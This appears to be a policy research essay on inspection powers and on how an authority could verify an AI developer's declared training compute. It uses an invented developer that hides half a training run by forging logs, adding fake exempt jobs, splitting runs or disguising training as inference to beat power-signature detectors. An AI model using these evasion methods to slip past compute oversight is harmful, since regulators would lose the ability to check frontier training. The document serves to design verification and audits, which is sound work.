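| Regime | Trigger | Who approves | Notice | Entry | Copying | Questioning | Penalty for refusal | Court review |
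|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission raid | Evidence of a suspected infringement | The Commission; also a judge for homes | None | Yes | Yes, but no seizure | Staff must explain facts and documents; interviews are voluntary | Up to 1% of yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover per day | EU courts, afterwards |
| US antitrust, civil demand | Reason to believe that someone has relevant material | Attorney General or head of the Antitrust Division | Time to comply | Only to read documents the company has selected | Yes, of those documents | Under oath | Court order to comply | Before complying |
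| US antitrust, criminal search | Probable cause | A judge | None | Yes | Agents can take originals | By grand jury subpoena | Prosecution for obstruction | After the search |
| ECB inspection | Supervision of a licensed bank | The ECB; also a judge where national law requires it | Five working days, or none if the inspection requires surprise | Yes | Yes | Staff must explain; outsiders can decline | Up to 10% of yearly turnover or twice the profit; the license as a last resort | EU courts |
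| US bank examination | A charter or deposit insurance | The agency | Fixed schedule; resident examiners at the largest banks | Yes | All records open to examiners | Under oath | Up to five years in prison for obstruction | In a prosecution |
| Tax visit (Germany, UK) | A tax position to check | The tax authority; a UK tribunal if asked | None in Germany; usually seven days in the UK | Yes, but no search | Scans or photographs in Germany; officers inspect documents in the UK | About cash records in Germany | Coercive fine or estimated tax in Germany; £300 plus £60 a day in the UK | Tax courts in Germany; tribunal in advance in the UK, if asked |
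| Tax data access (Germany) | A tax audit | The tax office | Normally a written order in advance | Read-only use of the company's system | Only exports made by the company | Staff must help with queries | €2,500 to €250,000, or daily penalties for delay | Tax courts |
| DORA inspection | Designation as a critical provider | The Lead Overseer | Reasonable notice, or none if it would defeat the inspection | Yes; outside the EU only with consent | Yes | Representatives must explain; others can decline | Up to 1% of daily turnover per day for six months; banks may have to leave | EU courts |
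| AI Act, models | Supplying a general-purpose model | The Commission | Written request with a deadline | No | Documents the developer sends, and access to the model | In writing | Up to 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million | EU courts |

The Commission, the ECB and the Lead Overseer must each issue a decision stating the subject and purpose of an inspection. If the Commission needs a national judge's approval to use force, the judge may ask why it suspects the company but can't question whether the inspection is necessary, under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex). The judge has the same limited role in an ECB inspection.

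### Suspicion or routine supervision

Two justifications for inspecting a company explain most of what the table shows. In the suspicion model, officials inspect a company only once they have evidence against it, and can then search it very thoroughly. The European Commission's *Inspections* page describes the targets of dawn raids as companies "suspected of being in breach" of competition law. Criminal searches in the United States also follow this model.

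In the routine-supervision model, officials can inspect a company because of what it is or does, such as holding a banking license, being a designated cloud provider, or having to file tax returns. An inspection doesn't imply wrongdoing.

Whether inspections are routine or based on suspicion largely determines who has to approve them. If an inspection is based on suspicion, somebody other than the investigators should be able to check the evidence, either before the search, as an American judge does, or afterwards, as the EU courts do. A routine inspection involves no such evidence, so the safeguard has to be a rule about whom officials inspect and when. For example, a statute sets the schedule for inspecting American banks, and the Supreme Court accepted neutral selection criteria for workplace inspections in Barlow's.

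The frequency of inspections differs for the same reason. A company may never experience a dawn raid, but a large euro area bank can expect at least one ECB inspection a year. Investigators on a dawn raid therefore have to collect a lot at once, whereas a bank inspector who forgets to ask for a file can request it next month.

The regimes differ in scope. Inspectors in a dawn raid must stay within the suspected infringement, while American bank examiners, who carry out routine supervision, can look at all of a bank's affairs. Some routine inspections are also limited. German tax auditors can demand only records that the law requires a company to keep, and DORA inspectors are limited to services for financial companies. In a routine inspection, the company's legal duties determine what officials may see.

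Routine supervision also gives an authority better ways to respond to a refusal, such as withdrawing a license, estimating a tax bill or telling banks to change suppliers. The Commission relies mainly on fines, and has only three years to impose one for obstruction, compared with five for the infringement itself. Its investigative steps can restart these periods, up to a total of twice their original length. If a company appeals against a fine, the EU courts can increase it.

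An authority can use both routine surveillance and "for-cause" inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Inspections to Protect the Food Supply* distinguishes the two and says that high-risk domestic facilities must have a routine inspection at least every three years.

The Bank of Italy uses a similar mixture to choose which small mutual banks to inspect, according to *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020). Each year it excludes the banks that pass its standard tests, ranks the others with a computer program, and inspects as many as its staff can manage in each part of the country. Supervisors also add about seven banks by hand, for example after a tip from a whistleblower. The ranking rule is secret, which helps keep the visits unexpected. For businesses without a license, however, a secret rule might not satisfy the European Court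 of Human Rights, which criticized Italy's tax inspections partly because outsiders couldn't check how officials chose their targets.

A duty to report training compute most resembles the duty to file a tax return. The developer calculates a figure about itself, has a reason to understate it, and submits it to an authority that can't thoroughly check every filing. Banking is a weaker comparison because AI developers don't need a license to train a model. A reporting duty would justify routine checks, but legislators would still have to create the power to carry them out on site. The AI Act doesn't create that power for models.

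### What surprise adds

The main argument for dawn raids is that a company that expects inspectors can alter or delete its records. Surprise leaves less time to destroy evidence but still leaves some, as the deletions during the raids on Nexans and International Flavors & Fragrances show.

A company can also behave well only while inspectors are present, so inspections usually need to be hard to predict. *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) explains this using restaurant inspections in Las Vegas, where many casinos and malls contain several restaurants and inspectors often visit more than one per trip. The first inspection can easily warn the other restaurants, much as the FBI's search of Tokai Rika's subsidiary warned the rest of the company.

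Surprise matters less if someone outside the company already has a copy of the records. A Polish business that changes an old VAT entry creates a mismatch with the monthly file it already submitted, however much notice it gets of an audit. Resident examiners at a bank also see many reports before anyone has a reason to rewrite them. But a copy may not expose an entry that was false from the beginning. An unannounced visit wouldn't necessarily expose it either, unless inspectors could compare it with other evidence.

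Two studies suggest that regulators can influence banks' reporting without arriving unannounced. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examined an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance. Banks under less surveillance did more earnings management, using accounting choices to influence the profits they reported. Brazil's central bank uses software to help supervise banks. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found that supervisory actions prompted by this software led banks to reveal inconsistencies in their reported credit risk.

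A preservation order might replace some surprise visits. Some respondents to the EU's consultation on revising Regulation 1/2003 thought such orders could be less intrusive than dawn raids, according to Hogan Lovells. Others thought existing duties to preserve evidence were enough and worried about the cost of changing IT systems. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025) argues that the costs would probably far outweigh the benefits. A more basic problem is that an order reveals to a dishonest company which records the authority wants, so it would work best where deleting those records would leave a trace.

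### Experiments in hospitals and nursing homes

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested whether surprise helps inspectors find problems by randomly assigning 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Hospitals are a distant comparison for companies hiding evidence.

All 23 hospitals received a date for a management meeting and expected inspectors to visit in the two days before it. The inspectors came as planned to the 11 hospitals in the announced group but arrived about three months early at the other 12. At each hospital, a doctor and a nurse spent two days checking up to 113 indicators of good practice, such as whether staff identified patients properly.

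The visits produced 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings from unannounced visits and 96.5% of those from announced visits. Compliance was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had expected unannounced visits to find problems in 10% of ratings, compared with 5% for announced visits, and the interval rules out a difference that large. They found no significant difference on the most important safety standards either.

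The trial is much less informative about companies with something to hide. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, the official approval of a hospital's quality. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew the date therefore had no formal incentive to prepare. Compliance was also so high that a surprise visit could reveal little. And the inspectors were observing current practice, and faking that for two days is harder than editing an old log.

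By contrast, an earlier Australian pilot study cited by Ehlers and colleagues suggested that more organizations would fail accreditation if inspectors gave only short notice.

*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) found only three relevant articles in the scientific literature. Inspectors then visited Dutch nursing homes twice for the study, first unannounced and later with notice. The unannounced visits didn't reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better idea of the quality of care. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organized, presumably because the right managers and documents were available.

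### Evidence from banks

Banks are a closer comparison because they have a financial reason to look safer than they are. Before the ECB took over supervising large banks in 2014, it reviewed the quality of their loans and other assets. *Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer et al., 2020) found that banks reduced their riskier securities and lending after the ECB announced the review. After the review ended, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier lending.

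This is good evidence that advance notice changes what inspectors see, particularly where a company can make a change and quickly reverse it. The banks really did hold fewer risky securities during the review, so this isn't evidence of forgery. A developer can't undo a finished training run in the same way, and would have to falsify the records to hide it.

The Bank of Italy's inspections of mutual banks came as a surprise. On average, it inspected 77 of them a year and left 66 eligible ones uninspected. Passalacqua and colleagues argue that the choice was close to random because it depended heavily on staffing and geography. Inspected banks increased the loans they classified as bad by about 3.6%, where a bad loan is one whose borrower is insolvent or in a similar position. They did so within a quarter of the inspection, which suggests that they had been hiding bad loans. The inspectors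 could read internal documents and emails about each borrower, which banks don't include in their regular reports.

However, announced inspections seem to have similar benefits. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis) examines 22 on-site inspections that the ECB carried out in 2021 and 2022 after notifying the banks. The banks then set aside more money against bad property loans, and the increase lasted at least two years. After the ECB's desk-based reviews, the increase was smaller and faded within six months. The ECB had chosen the banks according to risk, so the inspections may not explain the whole difference.

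None of these three bank studies compares announced and unannounced inspections of similar banks. The Italian and ECB results are evidence for going on site and reading the files, with or without notice. The case for surprise inspections is strongest where only the company has the records and can change them without leaving a trace.

### Evidence collected for another purpose

Officials generally can't use what they find in an inspection for an unrelated legal purpose, a rule called purpose limitation. In EU competition law, the rule covers written requests and interviews as well as dawn raids. EU merger law similarly allows information to be used only for "the relevant request, investigation or hearing" (Better Regulation's *Article 17 Professional secrecy*). DORA and the AI Act have their own restrictions.

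Purpose limitation has a somewhat different function in each model. When officials need suspicion to inspect, it reinforces the ban on fishing expeditions. In routine supervision, companies have to reveal a great deal even if they have done nothing wrong, and they will probably be more open if they know the information won't reach every other part of the government.

The restriction has exceptions. European competition authorities can exchange evidence with one another under certain conditions, and an accidental discovery can justify a new investigation. American law seems more permissive, at least in the cases covered here. Justice Department lawyers can show a grand jury the documents they obtained through a civil demand, and the Supreme Court in Burger allowed the police to use evidence of a separate crime.

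A compute authority in the EU couldn't count on receiving logs from a dawn raid or a DORA inspection. It would need its own inspection power or a law that expressly allowed other authorities to share evidence with it. Legislators would also have to decide whether it could share its own findings with other authorities, since the tax office might want a list of a developer's chips and a competition authority might want emails about renting them.

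## Which powers would confirm a training compute figure

Suppose a compute authority had the combined powers of the regulators in the earlier sections and used them on the invented developer. That developer trained a model for 30 days on 16,384 H100s but declared 14.3 days, so it reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10^25. The inspectors would want to know which chips existed, how long they ran, what they ran, and whether the developer left out any clusters or runs.

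| Power | Chips | Duration | Workload | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | Developer's word | Developer's word | Developer's word | Developer's word |
| Entry and chip count | Yes, on the day | No | No | Only at the sites visited |
| Copying logs | Partly | Yes, if genuine | Partly | Only on the logged clusters |
| Sealing | No | No | No | No |
| Questioning staff | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
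| Read-only system access | Partly | Yes, if genuine | Partly | Only on connected systems |
| Standard file | Developer's word, but easy to test | Same | Same | Gaps in the file |
| Cloud and power suppliers' records | Yes, for rented chips | An upper limit | No | Yes, if the authority knows whom to ask |

### Trying the powers one at a time

If the authority requested the scheduler log in writing, the developer would send an edited log that ends after 14.3 days. Written requests are still useful because the developer has to keep all its answers consistent. If the authority also asked when engineers replaced failed chips, the developer would have to invent a shorter repair history, which the chip vendor's warranty records could contradict.

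Inspectors who counted the chips in the data center would find 16,384, the number the developer truthfully reported. A developer that lied about its chip count could move some chips to another building before an announced visit. The vendor's sales records would expose this, particularly if they list serial numbers, because inspectors could then ask where each missing chip went.

Copying the scheduler log on site is better than requesting it only if nobody has edited it yet. Here somebody probably edited it months ago, so the inspectors would be copying a forged log. They should therefore also copy records that the forger may have overlooked, such as old backups and the storage system's list of when it saved each checkpoint. If the forger did not alter that list, it would include checkpoints saved up to two weeks after the run supposedly ended.

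Sealing can stop people from changing the evidence while inspectors work on the four questions, but it doesn't provide the answers. Sealing also doesn't prevent remote edits, but inspectors can detect those by comparing the log they copied on arrival with the same log when they leave.

Questioning works best on details that nobody has rehearsed. An engineer who has learned to say "about two weeks" may have no answer ready when asked who was on call in the fourth week, and inspectors can check any answer against the duty roster. The developer's best defense is to let very few people know how long the run lasted, which is hard at a large company. Baker and colleagues cite developers' published lists of core contributors, which include 85 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 for Meta's Llama 3 and 712 for Google's Gemini. They warn that automation could reduce these numbers. They also suggest that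 relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the authority, all for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something.

German tax auditors have read-only access to the systems of the taxpayers they audit. With the same access to an AI developer's systems, inspectors could choose their own queries. The developer might give them an account that can't see one of the clusters, but it would still have invoices for that cluster's electricity or rental, and inspectors could ask for the list of accounts and permissions before they start.

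If the developer rented its chips, the most useful supplier record would be the cloud company's invoice for 30 days. A developer could split the rental among several cloud companies or rent under a subsidiary's name, but the payments would appear in the group's accounts. If the developer owns the data center, the best outside record is probably the electricity bill.

### What the electricity bill proves

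Assume that each chip uses 1.3 kW while training, including its share of the server and the cooling. The cluster then draws

16,384 × 1.3 kW ≈ 21.3 MW

and uses the following amounts of electricity:

- declared run: 21.3 MW × 24 hours × 14.3 days ≈ 7.3 GWh
- true run: 21.3 MW × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ 15.3 GWh

The figure of 1.3 kW per chip seems about right. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an H100 server drew at most 8.4 kW during training, against a rated 10.2 kW. Such servers normally hold eight chips. Computing equipment can account for as much as 90% of a site's total load, so site power per chip is about 1.2 kW at the measured peak and about 1.4 kW at the rated one. With these values, the true run would use between 13.8 and 16.7 GWh, far more than the declared run.

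Idle chips use electricity too, so the expected total should include the 15.7 days when the developer says it wasn't training. At an assumed 0.3 kW per idle chip, those days add about 1.9 GWh, for a total of 9.2 GWh. A bill for 15.3 GWh would still exceed that by about 6 GWh.

This shows that the chips were busy, but not what they computed. A chip draws power whenever it works, whether it is training the declared model, answering customers' questions or repeating calculations that the Commission's guidelines exempt. Baker and colleagues see no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements, since utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. The developer could admit using all 15.3 GWh but say that half went to other work. It could also say that the declared run lasted 30 days at a poor 19% utilization.

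One solution from Baker and colleagues is to assume that developers use their chips efficiently. The authority estimates the best utilization achievable for that kind of work and calculates how many chip-hours the declared training needed. At 40% utilization, 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take 5.6 million of the 11.8 million chip-hours that the cluster had in those 30 days, and the developer would have to explain the other 6.2 million. This is hard on honest developers whose software is slow, and Baker and colleagues suggest offering them technical help.

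A developer could also keep its electricity bill low by running generators behind the meter or laying a hidden cable. Inspectors can look for both on a visit, and fuel purchases would reveal the generators.

### A standard compute file

A compute authority could require a file similar to the tax authorities' standard audit file, with an entry for every job on every large cluster, including exempt ones. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes signed training records that already contain several of the necessary fields, such as the data, the type of chip, the start and end times and a checksum of the logs (*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026)). The invented developer's entry might look like this:

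| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of job | Pre-training, counted |
| Model it started from | None |
| Cluster and chips | Cluster 1, 16,384 H100s, list of serial numbers |
| Start and end | 1 March, 00:00 to 15 March, 07:12 |
| Number format and utilization | 16-bit, 40% |
| Active parameters and tokens | 100 billion, 13.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Checkpoints | Date, step number and hash of each |
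| Outside records | Electricity meter number or cloud account |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches.

The authority's software could then run three tests:

1. It recalculates each job's compute from the parameters and tokens, and again from the chips and hours, then adds up all the jobs that contributed to the same model. The invented declaration passes.
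2. It adds up the chip-hours on each cluster and looks for gaps. The developer's file has nothing for more than two weeks, which would be odd for such an expensive cluster.
3. It compares the file with the cloud company's rental records or the power company's meter readings, and finds 15.3 GWh where it expected about 9.2.

A developer that knew about these tests would fill the gap. It could pass all three by adding a false entry for a second job of 15.7 days and labelling it exempt research. *Position* (2026), a paper on common formats for AI documentation, distinguishes between a record's integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, and its truthfulness, which somebody outside the company has to check. A valid signature on the false entry would only make it harder for the developer to deny having written it.

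The authority could reduce the problem by having the training software write the file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs jobs submitted by engineers and issues a signed record. So far the platform handles only classification and regression tasks on tables and images, which are far smaller than a month-long training run on 16,384 chips.

### What only technical tests could settle

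The inspectors can now show that the cluster was busy for 30 days, but the developer says it spent the last 15.7 days on unrelated research. The inspectors need to know whether the released model was trained for 14.3 days or all 30. More documents may not help, because a careful forger can make the records of a fake exempt job look just like those of a real one.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for checking a training compute figure. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would then test whether the training described in the transcript produces the finished model. Rerunning all of it would take as much computation as the original training, so they would rerun only short segments between checkpoints, as in proof-of-learning.

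Suppose the invented developer shortens its transcript by removing every second checkpoint and half the data. Each remaining segment then covers about twice as much training as the transcript records, and an inspector who reruns one with the declared data should fall well short of the next checkpoint. The inspector can use a much smaller cluster than the developer did. One minute of training on 16,384 chips would take a little over two hours on 128, if the smaller cluster ran equally efficiently.

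The results won't match exactly even if the developer is honest, because the same computation can produce different numbers on different hardware, and sometimes on the same hardware (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026). *SciCheck* and *OVIG* (2026), two proposals for checking training, therefore accept small deviations, though a larger tolerance leaves more room for forgery.

These protocols also address a different problem from a compute audit. In *OVIG*, a company hires somebody else to train its model, and random reruns check that the trainer did the work before it gets paid. An underreporting developer, by contrast, has done more work than it admits. It can start from the true transcript and might use more computation on a forgery than it used on the original run. Shavit considers this problem harder than ordinary proof-of-learning and leaves it open. Two years later,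 Baker and colleagues still had only rules of thumb against forged transcripts and expected that new attacks might get past them.

Inspectors could also compare a checkpoint with the data the developer says it used. Language models temporarily do better on text they have just trained on, so a checkpoint contains traces of recent data. However, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show all the expected traces and still have trained on additional data. The comparison is therefore bad at detecting lies like the invented developer's, which hid almost 15 trillion tokens.

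Liu and Sharma prefer to record the training as it happens. Their software takes a fingerprint of the model at every update, links the fingerprints in a chain, and reruns a random sample of the updates. A developer that cut out half the updates would leave a break in the chain. They tested the method on models of up to 2 billion parameters, where training took up to 19% longer. At that rate, a 30-day run would need almost six extra days. The faster version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines. The developer supposedly can't forge it, but that is a strong assumption when the developer has so much to gain.

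### Records from chips, meters and networks

Shavit would also make the chips keep records. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's main example, a chip's built-in software would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and store the hash. The developer would have to produce a matching transcript for any snapshot that inspectors found. Suppose the developer owned 100,000 chips and had used 16,384 of them for 15.7 days on the hidden part of the run. Inspectors who checked 17 chips at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot from that period.

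Ansari describes a later design in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure counts the FLOP without double-counting. This would come closest to measuring what the law requires. But many existing chips lack the security features that Shavit's plan needs, and Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to circumvent such technical methods until research advances substantially.

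Sensors outside the chips require less trust in the developer's hardware. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations where a developer declared training runs as inference (using a finished model, for example to answer customers) but did not otherwise hide them, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of the runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. With the best disguise they found, 13% of runs went undetected for a whole day, but in a small real test, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more compute.

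The meter must take at least two readings a second, which an ordinary billing meter is far too slow to do, and the authority would have to install it before the run. Its readings also wouldn't disprove the hypothetical developer's excuse that the compute went to exempt research, because such research can involve training too and would produce a similar rhythm.

Probes on individual chips provide more detail. Kimpson and colleagues mention one that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether a chip's electric current matches the work its operator declared. The test covered only a single Nvidia H200 and did not include an operator who adapts how they disguise the work to evade the detector. Such probes would also need their own regulation and protection against tampering, according to *Workload Identification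 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

Auditors could also monitor the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would hash everything entering or leaving a data center, and an auditor could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop the training itself. The device exists only as a specification for now, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

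### Hidden clusters, split runs and missing stages

All of these tests require the authority to know that the cluster exists. Shavit proposes tracing chips from the factory and keeping a register of their owners, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. But a register started now would miss the large number of chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. The authority would have to fill this gap using vendors' sales records, large electricity connections and tips from people who build or supply data centers.

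A developer can also split one run between two known clusters. The first trains the model for 14.3 days. The second, perhaps at a partner company, continues from the last checkpoint, and its operator reports a separate run. Shavit proposes making every new model start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate from a short code, which proves that the model started from nothing. For any other run, the developer would have to name the starting model, as in the standard file above, and the authority could add the compute of the two runs together. If the partner is abroad, the authority can do this only when it can get the foreign file.

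Leaving out a stage of training may be more tempting, because it can pass for an honest misunderstanding. Another developer might correctly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training but omit 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The true total, 1.1 × 10^25, is over the threshold. Much of the reinforcement learning computation may go into the attempts, and on a power meter both these and the generation of synthetic data would look like answering customers.

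Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data before a run begins, but sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning that generates its data during the run. Inspectors could instead compare the amount of text a cluster generated with the amount customers received. A large surplus probably went into training or evaluation. Evaluation is exempt, so inspectors would still have to find out which it was, most likely from the job's code and the engineers who ran it.

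### The danger of copying a model

A developer could tolerate the theft of an inspector's copy of an invoice, but the theft of a checkpoint would be far more serious. The hypothetical developer's weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone who had them could use the model without paying to train it. An office that stored checkpoints from every large developer would be a very attractive target for spies.

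Inspectors can do most of a compute audit without taking away any model weights. They need the logs, but for the checkpoints they can usually take only hashes, which would let them detect whether the developer later swapped a file. The developer then has to keep the checkpoints until the audit ends, and Shavit notes that each one may require terabytes of storage for the largest models.

Rerunning a segment requires the weights and data. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer loads its files there, the cluster checks them against the hashes and reruns the segment, and the inspectors learn only whether the test succeeded. Baker and colleagues would also have the developer's staff check that nobody leaves with a storage device. They list building such clusters among the remaining work.

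### Whether inspectors would have the skills

An official who can't read a scheduler log won't notice a forged one, and people who can read one usually earn more at an AI developer than at a regulator. The developer could also assign several good engineers to the forgery. This gap in expertise is a serious objection to relying on the technical tests, which very few people have ever carried out.

Inspectors' own technical expertise matters much less for the rest of the audit. An accountant can see that an electricity bill for 15.3 GWh doesn't match a declaration that accounts for only 9.2 GWh, and software can check a file in a standard format. Inspectors can have the developer's engineers operate the systems and explain each step, and they can borrow specialists from other agencies, as financial regulators do for cloud inspections.

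The number of inspectors needed may also be manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect training runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, 1,000 chip checks per inspector each year, and chips that record their own activity, so it is only a rough guide. An authority with a few developers to audit would need far fewer inspectors.

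Inspectors also have an advantage in timing, because the developer has to commit to its account before it knows how they will test it. Shavit suggests keeping some of the tests secret. Baker and colleagues add that an authority could store programs securely and examine them again once methods improve. The second examination might expose a forgery that the first one missed.

None of this helps much with the claim that the other 15.7 days were exempt research. Someone has to read the code and judge whether the supposed experiment makes sense, and a small authority may have to hire that person from one of the companies it inspects.
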